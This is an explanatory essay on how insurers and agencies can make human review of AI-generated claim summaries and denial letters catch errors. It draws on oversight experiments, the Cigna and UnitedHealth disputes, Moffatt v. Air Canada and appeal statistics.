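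An insurer can truthfully report that its adjusters do better overall with an AI tool, even if the tool makes things worse for the people whose files it gets wrong. Trials that compare people's work with and without AI measure the overall effect, while those that plant errors in the AI's output approximate the harm from its mistakes.

People sometimes ignore good advice as well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Presumably, the physicians with access didn't adopt the model's better answers or didn't ask for them in a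 useful way.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefits may be larger when physicians are trained in AI or when the system fits into a shared workflow. The physicians whom Qazi and colleagues misled were also trained, so training may help people use good advice without protecting them much from bad advice.

Some people conclude that the human reviewer should be removed. An essay published in JAMA in August 2026, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that AI alone outperforms AI with a physician wherever AI is consistently better than physicians working alone. This agrees with the last row of the table. Whether it applies to claims depends on the information and time the adjuster has. An adjuster with the plumber's note and enough time is probably better than the model at deciding what the plumber meant, which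 puts this task in the same category as the bird example. An adjuster who sees only the summary has no information that wasn't available to the model, so they can contribute little and may introduce new mistakes.

### Cigna's PxDx

The two best-known disputes about automated insurance decisions concern Cigna's PxDx system, which matches codes, and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need care. Neither system uses generative AI, so the disputes can't show how people read generated text, but they help show how workload and targets can affect human sign-off.

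Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the diagnosis on the claim isn't listed, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal company records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds.

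Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. No doctor can open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the doctors were approving batches of denials that the matching rule had already produced.

Cigna disputed the account. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that had been in use for years, and said it applied to routine, low-cost procedures that patients had already received, so nobody went without care. Patients are suing the company over its methods. According to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, a spokesperson said the process "is not powered by AI", and the chief executive told members of Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial".

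Even if both statements are true, they don't address the criticism, which is about the doctors. Cigna's best argument is that confirming a mismatch between two codes is mechanical and therefore quick. But then the doctor's signature adds no medical judgement, and it wouldn't help a patient whose clinic had entered the wrong code or who had an unusual reason for the test. As in the pipe claim, the harm from the alleged practice would be mostly financial.

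### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how many days of rehabilitation or nursing care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company in Minnesota. They allege that it used the tool to deny care and overrode the judgement of the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth denies this. It says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions rest on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

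The allegation most relevant to human review is that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which claimed that internal documents showed this goal. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee couldn't have granted one extra day without missing it. If it applied to an average over many patients, a longer stay for one would have required a shorter stay for another. Either way, employees would have had a reason to follow the forecast even though they had formal authority to depart from it.

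In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case but let two claims continue. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, those claims concern whether the insurer followed its own plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. That September the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases.

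In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

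By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company waited too long to raise it. These filings do not establish whether the tool or the clinicians made the decisions, so the central allegation remains unproven.

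### Nevada's drafts of unemployment appeal rulings

In September 2024, Gizmodo reported that Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation planned to use a generative AI system from Google to analyse transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings. The system would recommend whether the claimant should receive benefits and draft a ruling for a human referee to review. Officials hoped to clear a backlog left over from the pandemic. They said the system could cut the time for writing a ruling from several hours to about five minutes in some cases.

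The department's director said that no ruling would go out without human review. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, replied that there would be savings only if the review was cursory. The arithmetic supports her claim, at least for long hearings. An hour of speech produces about 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read, so a reviewer can't read the full transcript in five minutes.

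Unlike an adjuster with a summary, a referee who conducted the hearing heard the witnesses and may remember what they said. That memory would help the referee catch an invented fact that contradicts the testimony. It would help less in catching an omission, especially if the referee opened the draft weeks later, after dozens of similar hearings.

An error could also be unusually hard to undo. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services pointed out that a court reviewing the ruling generally can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If the referee signed a generated draft that misstated why someone had left a job, the misstatement would become an official finding that the court had to respect.

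The 2024 reporting describes a plan. It doesn't establish whether the system went on to draft live rulings or how it performed. The department promised human review, but assessing that review would require knowing how many drafts contained material errors and how many of those the referees corrected.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who worked on the experiment with risk scores, has argued that such promises can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions based solely on automation, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require the human role to be meaningful.

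He starts from the experimental evidence that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and treat groups differently when they depart from it. A rule that depends on their vigilance therefore gives little protection. The rule also makes a flawed system easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. That person also tends to get the blame when something goes wrong, despite often having had no part in choosing the system or the time allowed for review.

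Insurance offers some support for this. UnitedHealth's defence relies on distinguishing a guide from a decision, and doctors signed Cigna's denials. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state laws he had seen require a person to sign off on AI's proposals but do not specify what that involves. He said that over time people tend to simply approve what the computer suggests.

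Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice, with evidence from tests. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

A weak reviewer may still be much better than none. If an insurer removed its reviewers because they caught only 30% of errors, it would stop catching even those. People can also enforce a requirement that a person make the decision. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on plan documents that promised decisions by clinicians, and without that promise the plaintiffs might have had no case left.

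Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, which are harder to oversee than summaries. An official reading a defendant's file cannot check whether that person will miss a court date next month, so overruling a risk score replaces one guess with another. An adjuster who doubts the phrase "long-term corrosion and leakage" can check it against the plumber's note. Reviewers of generated text should therefore do better than reviewers of scores, if they have the documents and the time. But the physicians left errors in their replies to patients, which suggests that the advantage is smaller in practice than it sounds.

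Green could accept most of this, since he doesn't propose removing people and leaving the algorithms running. He and his critics still disagree about what to do when nobody has tested the oversight. His critics would keep the reviewer and hope for some benefit, while he would hold back the system until the agency had evidence that the oversight works. Green seems to have the better argument about refusing claims and benefits, because insurers have an option besides nominal review and no review. An insurer that can't show that its adjusters would have noticed "suddenly" can keep the model out of denials until it can.

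## Organising expert review so that errors are found

An insurer that wants adjusters to notice that the word "suddenly" is missing from a summary has to decide who reviews the summary, what they read first, how long they get and what happens when they disagree with it. Researchers have a fairly convincing account of what a reviewer needs, but there is less evidence on which review designs work, and most of it comes from people who don't handle claims.

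### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight is effective if, and only if, the person doing it has causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough to see when to change it), self-control (they are in a fit state to act) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but each condition points to a choice that an insurer has to make.

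Causal power is mostly about authority. If an adjuster corrects the summary but the denial letter still goes out with the old reason, the adjuster has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The adjuster needs the authority to stop the letter and to pay the claim, at least up to a stated amount. According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best suggested to state regulators that, as a test, a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Authority may also affect how well people understand what they oversee. In a simulated drone task in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash that followed, than those who had one.

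For epistemic access, the adjuster needs the plumber's note, the policy and enough time to read them, and should also know which mistakes the system made in testing. Sterz and colleagues recommend showing people real system errors during training, since this can help them recognise similar ones later.

Self-control includes staying attentive, so it depends on workload and job design. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a vehicle-oversight job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A full day of approving summaries could easily be as dull, and mixing review with ordinary claims work would probably help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy at work.

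Intentions depend partly on incentives. An adjuster whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly has a reason not to find errors. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it when they can't easily explain their reasons. An insurer can keep overrides from requiring extra paperwork by asking adjusters for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system.

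On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the oversight. An adjuster who has two minutes to review a claim and no authority to pay it is therefore not responsible in that sense, even if the adjuster's name is on the letter, but the insurer that set the time limit probably is.

### A review procedure, applied to the plumber's note

The following procedure is for a claim in which an error could change the decision.

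1. Read the key documents and record a provisional view of the facts.
2. Open the AI output and mark where it differs from that view.
3. Check each decisive statement at its source, reading the whole passage.
4. Look for what is missing, using a list of the facts on which cover depends.
5. Decide.
6. Record the reason for agreeing or disagreeing with the output.
7. Send any remaining doubt to someone with the right expertise before the decision takes effect.

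In the pipe claim, the error appears at step 2. The adjuster has already read the plumber's note and written "joint corroded, failed suddenly, probably covered", which doesn't match the summary's "long-term corrosion and leakage". Step 3 shows that leakage isn't in the note, and step 4 shows that the summary doesn't include an explanation of how the joint failed.

An adjuster who starts with the summary may find the corrosion at step 3 and stop reading. If the summary had mentioned only corrosion, they would depend entirely on step 4 and a list that includes the question "How did the pipe fail?", which they must answer from the file.

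Someone also has to choose the key documents for step 1. If the model chooses them, it can leave out the plumber's note for the same reason it left out "suddenly". A fixed list for each type of claim is safer. For escape of water, the list could include the notice of loss, any report on the cause, the repair estimate and the policy wording in force on the date of loss.

The reason recorded at step 6 should name the evidence, for example "The joint failed suddenly, according to the plumber's note". A reviewer would find that hard to write without opening the note, unlike "agree with summary".

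### Judging before seeing the answer

Much of the case for step 1 comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people stop and think. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

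When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the explanation immediately. They followed the AI's mistake 48% of the time instead of 64%. This is a large improvement, but people with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions. Over all questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well, at 57% and 56%, compared with 42% for people without it.

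People also found the forcing designs less pleasant to use, and rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Those who liked or trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an insurer that chooses a review screen by asking adjusters which one they prefer may pick the wrong one. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. But spending those 30 seconds reading the plumber's note seems a better use of an adjuster's time than watching a progress message.

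*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern among experts. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. They rarely revised their first answers, found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

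A reviewer who records a provisional view can become anchored to it. The insurer can limit this by asking for a provisional view of the facts ("How did the joint fail?") rather than the outcome ("Should we refuse?"), because few people feel much need to defend a note about what a document contains. The insurer also needs a firm rule for when to escalate a claim, since a reviewer who has committed to an answer may not feel any doubt.

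The strongest evidence against having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output comes from a randomised trial that used generated text. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and up to six diagnostic cases. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered alone first, then received the AI's view and a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed.

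| Workflow | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Own judgement first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Own judgement only | 75% | not reported |

The three-point gap between the AI workflows wasn't statistically significant (95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6), and neither was the difference in time. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval from 1.1 to 16).

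The trial by Everett and colleagues measured average performance with advice that was usually good and contained no planted errors. The model working alone had the highest average score. An insurer asks people to review summaries to find the faulty ones, so the experiments that measured responses to wrong advice are more relevant, even though they used pictures.

Everett and colleagues also noticed in the transcripts that the physician's answer seemed to influence the model, even though they had told it to analyse each case before considering that answer. An insurer that wants an independent second look from a model shouldn't include the adjuster's provisional view in the prompt.

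### Forced questions about a draft

Another way to slow people down is to ask them questions about what the AI has written. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five workplace tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

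The results are less clear than the paper's conclusion that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered those questions accepted faulty drafts less often than people who answered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and questions about assumptions were associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions (odds ratio 0.45). Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

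This is a weak basis for adding generic questions to a review screen. A question that directs the adjuster to the plumber's note may work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Passages, explanations and marked uncertainty

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best comparison of what to show reviewers beside an AI's answer. In the study, 162 members of the public checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, a task close to checking a claims extract. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group was given the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

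The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy (86%, 83% and 81%), but they made very different mistakes. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
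| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The explanations saved time mainly by persuading people to agree. Participants who read them also trusted the extracting AI more, even though the explanations supposedly came from a different AI. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the explanation group would, at the same rates, have been about 95% accurate overall, compared with 90% for people with the full article. An insurer that measured only overall accuracy would therefore choose the design that catches the fewest errors.

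Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, so an explanation that argued both sides might do less harm. The passages had a weakness too. People with the full text did best on answers that combined several parts of an article, although their lead over the passage group wasn't significant after correction. A claim summary consists largely of such answers, and three passages about corrosion might leave out the sentence containing "suddenly".

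The order of the evidence also seems to matter. In a test described in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people who received evidence sentences one at a time, most useful first, verified claims successfully 94% of the time. People who received a selected set succeeded 74% of the time and read more sentences (3.85 on average, compared with 2.48). *HoT* (2025) reports that highlighting the supporting facts helped 63 students check answers faster, but cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. Highlighting "corroded" but not "suddenly" may therefore be worse than highlighting nothing.

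Links alone are not enough because few people open them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, and that rates were even lower for the other chat systems. User satisfaction still stayed high. Adjusters have more reason to check than casual users, but the screen should still display the cited paragraph, with the full document one click away.

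Marking uncertain statements has less support. Buçinca and colleagues tested one plain design that warned people when the AI was unsure, and it did not differ significantly from an explanation without the warning. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people who saw sources with wording matched to the model's confidence were the most likely to feel they had enough information, but that feeling could make a reviewer stop reading too early. Uncertainty marks also can't help with errors that the model makes confidently, such as treating every corroded joint as a gradual loss.

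### A second independent reader

None of these experiments tested a second reader, though in theory adding one could substantially increase the share of errors caught. If two adjusters each caught 30% of material errors, independently of each other, together they would catch 51% (1 − 0.7²). If each caught 70%, together they would catch 91%.

In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that half the errors are easy and each adjuster catches 60% of them, while the other half are omissions that neither catches. Each adjuster still catches 30% of all errors, but together they catch only 42%. A second adjuster who reads the same summary and the same three passages finds fewer additional errors than one who starts from the file.

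The second reader also has to work without seeing the first reader's conclusion, or they end up checking a colleague's judgement instead of forming their own. Using two readers doubles the labour, and a third person has to settle disagreements. For most claims, the insurer would probably do better to give one person twice as long. A second reader makes more sense for large denials that depend on an interpretation, where another hour with the same documents may not change the first reader's mind.

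### What six minutes can certify

At two minutes a page, reading the 62-page file takes 124 minutes. A six-minute review covers three pages at that speed, or about 5% of the file. Checking only the 20 atomic claims in the summary would still take 11 minutes, at the 33 seconds per answer that people needed with passages in front of them.

Six minutes can be enough to check the statement that matters most, if the adjuster knows where to look. The adjuster could spend two minutes on the plumber's note, two on the policy page with the cover and the exclusion, one on comparing the summary with both, and one on recording the reason. That leaves no time for the photographs, the estimate or the other documents.

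A short review can work well when the reviewer already knows the facts. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted notes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinician who has just seen the patient can compare the note with memory. An adjuster who has inspected a damaged kitchen and spoken to the plumber can do much the same, but one who receives the claim from a queue has no memory of the facts to check it against.

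Reviewers should sign only for what they have read. After six minutes on the pipe claim, the adjuster can certify that the stated cause of loss matches the plumber's note and that the quoted exclusion matches the policy in force on 14 January, but not that the summary is complete or that nothing else in the file contradicts it. If the record lists the pages read, anyone who relies on the review later can see this limit.

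This limit matters most when a denial depends on something being absent. "Nothing in the file indicates a sudden failure" is a statement about all 62 pages, so no selection of passages can support it. Searching for "sudden" would help, but could miss a handwritten note or a plumber's remark that the joint "let go", so a denial on these grounds requires someone to read the whole file.

Fully reading all 10,000 files in the invented monthly caseload would take about 20,700 hours. The insurer can make the workload manageable by limiting full readings to the claims with the most at stake. If the automatic checks work as assumed earlier, they flag 135 of the 1,000 claims heading for denial.

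| Claims | Number | Review | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, heading for denial | 135 | Full reading | 279 |
| Not flagged, heading for denial | 865 | Six minutes | 87 |
| Flagged, other | 1,215 | Six minutes | 122 |
| Total | 2,215 | | about 487 |

This is roughly the work of three full-time employees. At $60 an hour, a full reading costs $124. If it catches 70% of errors, a full reading of a $17,400 denial is worth the money when the chance that the denial is wrongful is above about 1%. The six-minute reviews are the weak part of the plan, because each would have to include at least one document that bears on the reason for denial, and any denial that rests on missing evidence would have to move to the top row.

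The insurer shouldn't count on the model to free up the hours needed for expert review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and didn't consistently save time, though many felt less burdened.

### Who can answer which question

A reviewer can have time, authority and the whole file and still not know the answer. Sterz and colleagues treat domain expertise as one source of epistemic access. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. But a claim usually raises several kinds of question, and expertise in one doesn't carry over to the others.

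| Question about the pipe claim | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary match the plumber's note? | Any careful adjuster | The note |
| Could the joint have corroded for years without leaking? | A plumber or building engineer | Photographs, and the joint if anyone kept it |
| Is a sudden failure of a corroded joint a "sudden escape of water"? | A coverage specialist | The policy wording and relevant court decisions |
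| Is $18,400 a fair price for the repair? | A building estimator | The estimate, photographs and local prices |
| If a visitor slipped on the wet floor, was their treatment necessary? | A clinician in a suitable specialty | The medical records |

Answering the first question exposes the error and requires no special qualification. Adjusters can therefore read the summaries without an engineer checking every one, provided they recognise when a question is about plumbing, law or medicine rather than the contents of the file. Conversely, a physician who reviews a denial may be well qualified to judge the treatment but not to notice that the model has quoted an exclusion from the wrong edition of the policy.

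### Keeping skill when the model writes the first draft

Step 1 requires an adjuster who can pick out the important documents and work out what happened. People learn to do this by building accounts of losses from raw files, work that the summariser takes over. Experienced adjusters may get slower at it or stop trusting their own reading, and new ones may never learn it. Eventually the insurer could have reviewers who can check a statement against a passage but can't tell when the summary has left out the question the claim depends on.

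This worry is plausible, but the experiments on review design can't show how fast it happens, because they tested people over one or two sessions. The sensible precautions take little time, so they can be adopted without waiting for better evidence. Each adjuster could summarise two files a month without the model, which would take about two hours per file, or roughly 2% of their working time. If the files are chosen at random, the summaries can also serve as new reference answers for testing the system.

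New adjusters probably need more than that. An insurer could have them handle claims from the documents alone for their first few months, then introduce the summaries along with examples of errors the system has made. An adjuster who has already handled a few dozen burst-pipe claims will know to ask how the joint failed.

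## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and correcting past decisions

When an adjuster refuses a claim, the insurer has to tell the policyholder why, and a generative model may draft the letter. The letter can be wrong even if the summary was accurate. If nobody gives the model the adjuster's reason, it will supply one that is common in letters about similar losses, even if that reason played no part in the decision. It can also cite a clause that isn't in the policy.

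A false reason also leads the policyholder to challenge the wrong point. Someone who reads that the policy excludes corroded pipes may pay an expert to show that the pipe was sound, when the adjuster refused the claim because the leak was gradual.

### Checking a denial letter

The check compares the letter with the recorded decision, the policy and the evidence.

1. Mark every reason, fact, amount and clause in the letter.
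2. Compare each reason with the one the adjuster recorded before the model wrote the draft.
3. Find each clause in the policy in force on the date of loss, and read the whole clause.
4. Trace each fact to the original document, not to the summary.
5. If the decision itself rests on a fact or clause that fails these checks, stop the letter and return the claim to the adjuster.
6. Check that the letter explains how to challenge the decision, and by when.

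Suppose that the adjuster on the pipe claim trusted the faulty summary, recorded "refused, gradual leakage", and received this draft:

> We are unable to pay your claim. Your plumber found long-term corrosion and leakage. Your policy excludes any loss involving a corroded pipe.

Step 2 shows that the draft gives a different reason from the adjuster's, and step 3 shows that the policy has no such exclusion. An editor could fix both problems by citing the real exclusion for gradual leakage. The letter would then match the decision and the policy, but it would still be wrong, because step 4 shows that the plumber never reported leakage. Better wording can't fix this, so the claim goes back to the adjuster, who reads the note and pays:

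> We have accepted your claim. Your plumber wrote that the joint had corroded but failed suddenly, and your policy covers sudden escape of water. We will pay $17,400, which is the repair estimate of $18,400 less your $1,000 deductible.

If an engineer had also reported months of dripping, a refusal might be right. The letter would then have to describe both versions, quote the real exclusion and explain why the adjuster preferred the engineer's account.

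Some software reduces the risk by having the adjuster supply the reasons. The chief executive of Voltaire describes his company's product in Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The software retrieves policy language and drafts the letter around a position the insurer has already taken. He suggests tracking how faithfully letters reproduce the policy and how often they contain unsupported content, but gives no results for his product.

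### Reasons, disclosure and the right to challenge

American health insurers have some of the more detailed duties. KFF explains that the Affordable Care Act (ACA) based the claims and appeals rules for all private health coverage on those for employer plans, and added the option of external review. KFF also reports that Utah requires organisations to tell the public, the insurance department, the providers in their network and each enrollee if they use AI to review the need for treatment.

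A patient couldn't learn from a general notice of this kind whether a model had misread their records. A more useful denial letter would state that a model had summarised the file, list the documents the decision was based on, and offer copies. The policyholder in the pipe claim could then compare the stated reason with the plumber's note.

In Europe, the GDPR gives people subject to a solely automated decision the rights to human intervention, to contest the decision, and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights may not apply if an adjuster made the decision after reading a summary. Explaining how the model works also wouldn't answer the policyholder's main question, which is what evidence of leakage the insurer has.

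### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian case tested whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

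Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed to the correct information on the linked page and to the terms of its tariff. Rivers (2024) rejected all three arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. He took the first to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also reasoned that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another, because they had no reason to know that one was more accurate.

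Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

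The ruling has little formal authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today notes, isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also made a poor case, as it did not produce the tariff it relied on or offer evidence of a different fare. Nor did it explain how the chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't establish whether a generative model was involved. An insurer would presumably produce its policy, and a court might give more weight to the policy's wording.

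The reasoning is still persuasive for insurers because it doesn't depend on the technology. If an insurer gave a false reason in a letter, it would be a weak excuse to say that the correct clause was one click away.

### Whether appeals catch what review misses

An insurer might accept weak review of denials because people can appeal. The best figures for testing this argument come from American health insurance. The table draws on three KFF reports from 2026: *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Marketplace plans are individual policies sold under the ACA, and the table covers those sold on the federal site, HealthCare.gov.

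| Plans and year | Denials | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, claims after care, 2024 | About 85 million of 451 million in-network claims (19%) | 0.3% (at least 262,982) | 34% |
| Marketplace, prior authorisation, 2025 | 18% of standard requests | Not available | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%) | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
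| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2025 | 12% of standard requests | Not available | 67% |

The 34% overturn rate follows from KFF's statement that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, but KFF's published counts imply that 63% were upheld and 37% overturned. The Medicare Advantage rows don't show that appeals became less successful, because the 2025 figures cover only standard requests at the largest insurers. KFF also had to weight those figures by enrolment, since insurers don't have to publish the number of requests or appeals.

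A high success rate among the few who appeal does not give the error rate among all denials. At the 2024 Medicare Advantage rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 115 appeals, of which 93 would succeed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the other 885 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so the appeals data alone are consistent with an error rate from 9.3% to 97.8%. People who appeal probably have stronger cases or more help than those who don't.

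Even the 9.3% may be too high, because some appeals succeed only after the doctor sends a missing document. An executive at a large Illinois medical practice estimates that about 60% of its overturned denials came from administrative errors, such as missing records or confusion about the requirements (*Patients who fight health insurance denials often win*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) drew such a sample from the denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that 13% of the denied authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the denied payment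 requests met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurers' billing rules. Each estimate comes from 250 files, so either could be off by a few percentage points. In some cases, insurers had cited missing documentation when the existing records were sufficient.

More than 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded that year, about six times the 13% error rate in the sample. But patients and doctors appealed only 7.5% of denials, so roughly 6% of all denials were successfully appealed. Even if all of those denials were wrong, appeals would have corrected only about half of the wrongful denials. This comparison is rough, because the error rate covers one week at 15 insurers and the appeal figures cover a whole year at all Medicare Advantage insurers.

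In the invented caseload, 50 of the 1,000 claims heading for denial have a faulty summary. If reviewers correct 30% of these, 35 remain. At the 2024 Medicare Advantage rates, appeals would correct about three of them, and at the marketplace rates probably none. Wrongful denials may attract more appeals than average, but people would have to appeal about 62% of the 35 to get half of them corrected.

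Many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert. Of the denials that marketplace insurers upheld in 2024, patients took about 4% to external review. Pennsylvania set up its own external review in 2024, with an online form. *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* (Chatlani, 2025) reports that reviewers overturned half of the 517 denials they considered in the first year.

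If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to request it. HHS OIG has suggested that this automatic review may encourage plans to examine the first appeal more carefully, which could partly explain their higher reversal rates.

Success rates also differ by type of care. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) reports that plans reversed 95% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, though patients and providers appealed only 18% of such denials. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports reversal rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

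The person who hears an appeal should start from the original documents and should not be the adjuster who refused the claim. Otherwise, the same AI-generated summary could mislead the insurer twice. The person hearing the appeal should also record whether a successful appeal depended on new evidence or on documents the insurer already had. If the insurer already had the documents, it should check whether the same fault affected other claims.

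### Reopening decisions after a fault

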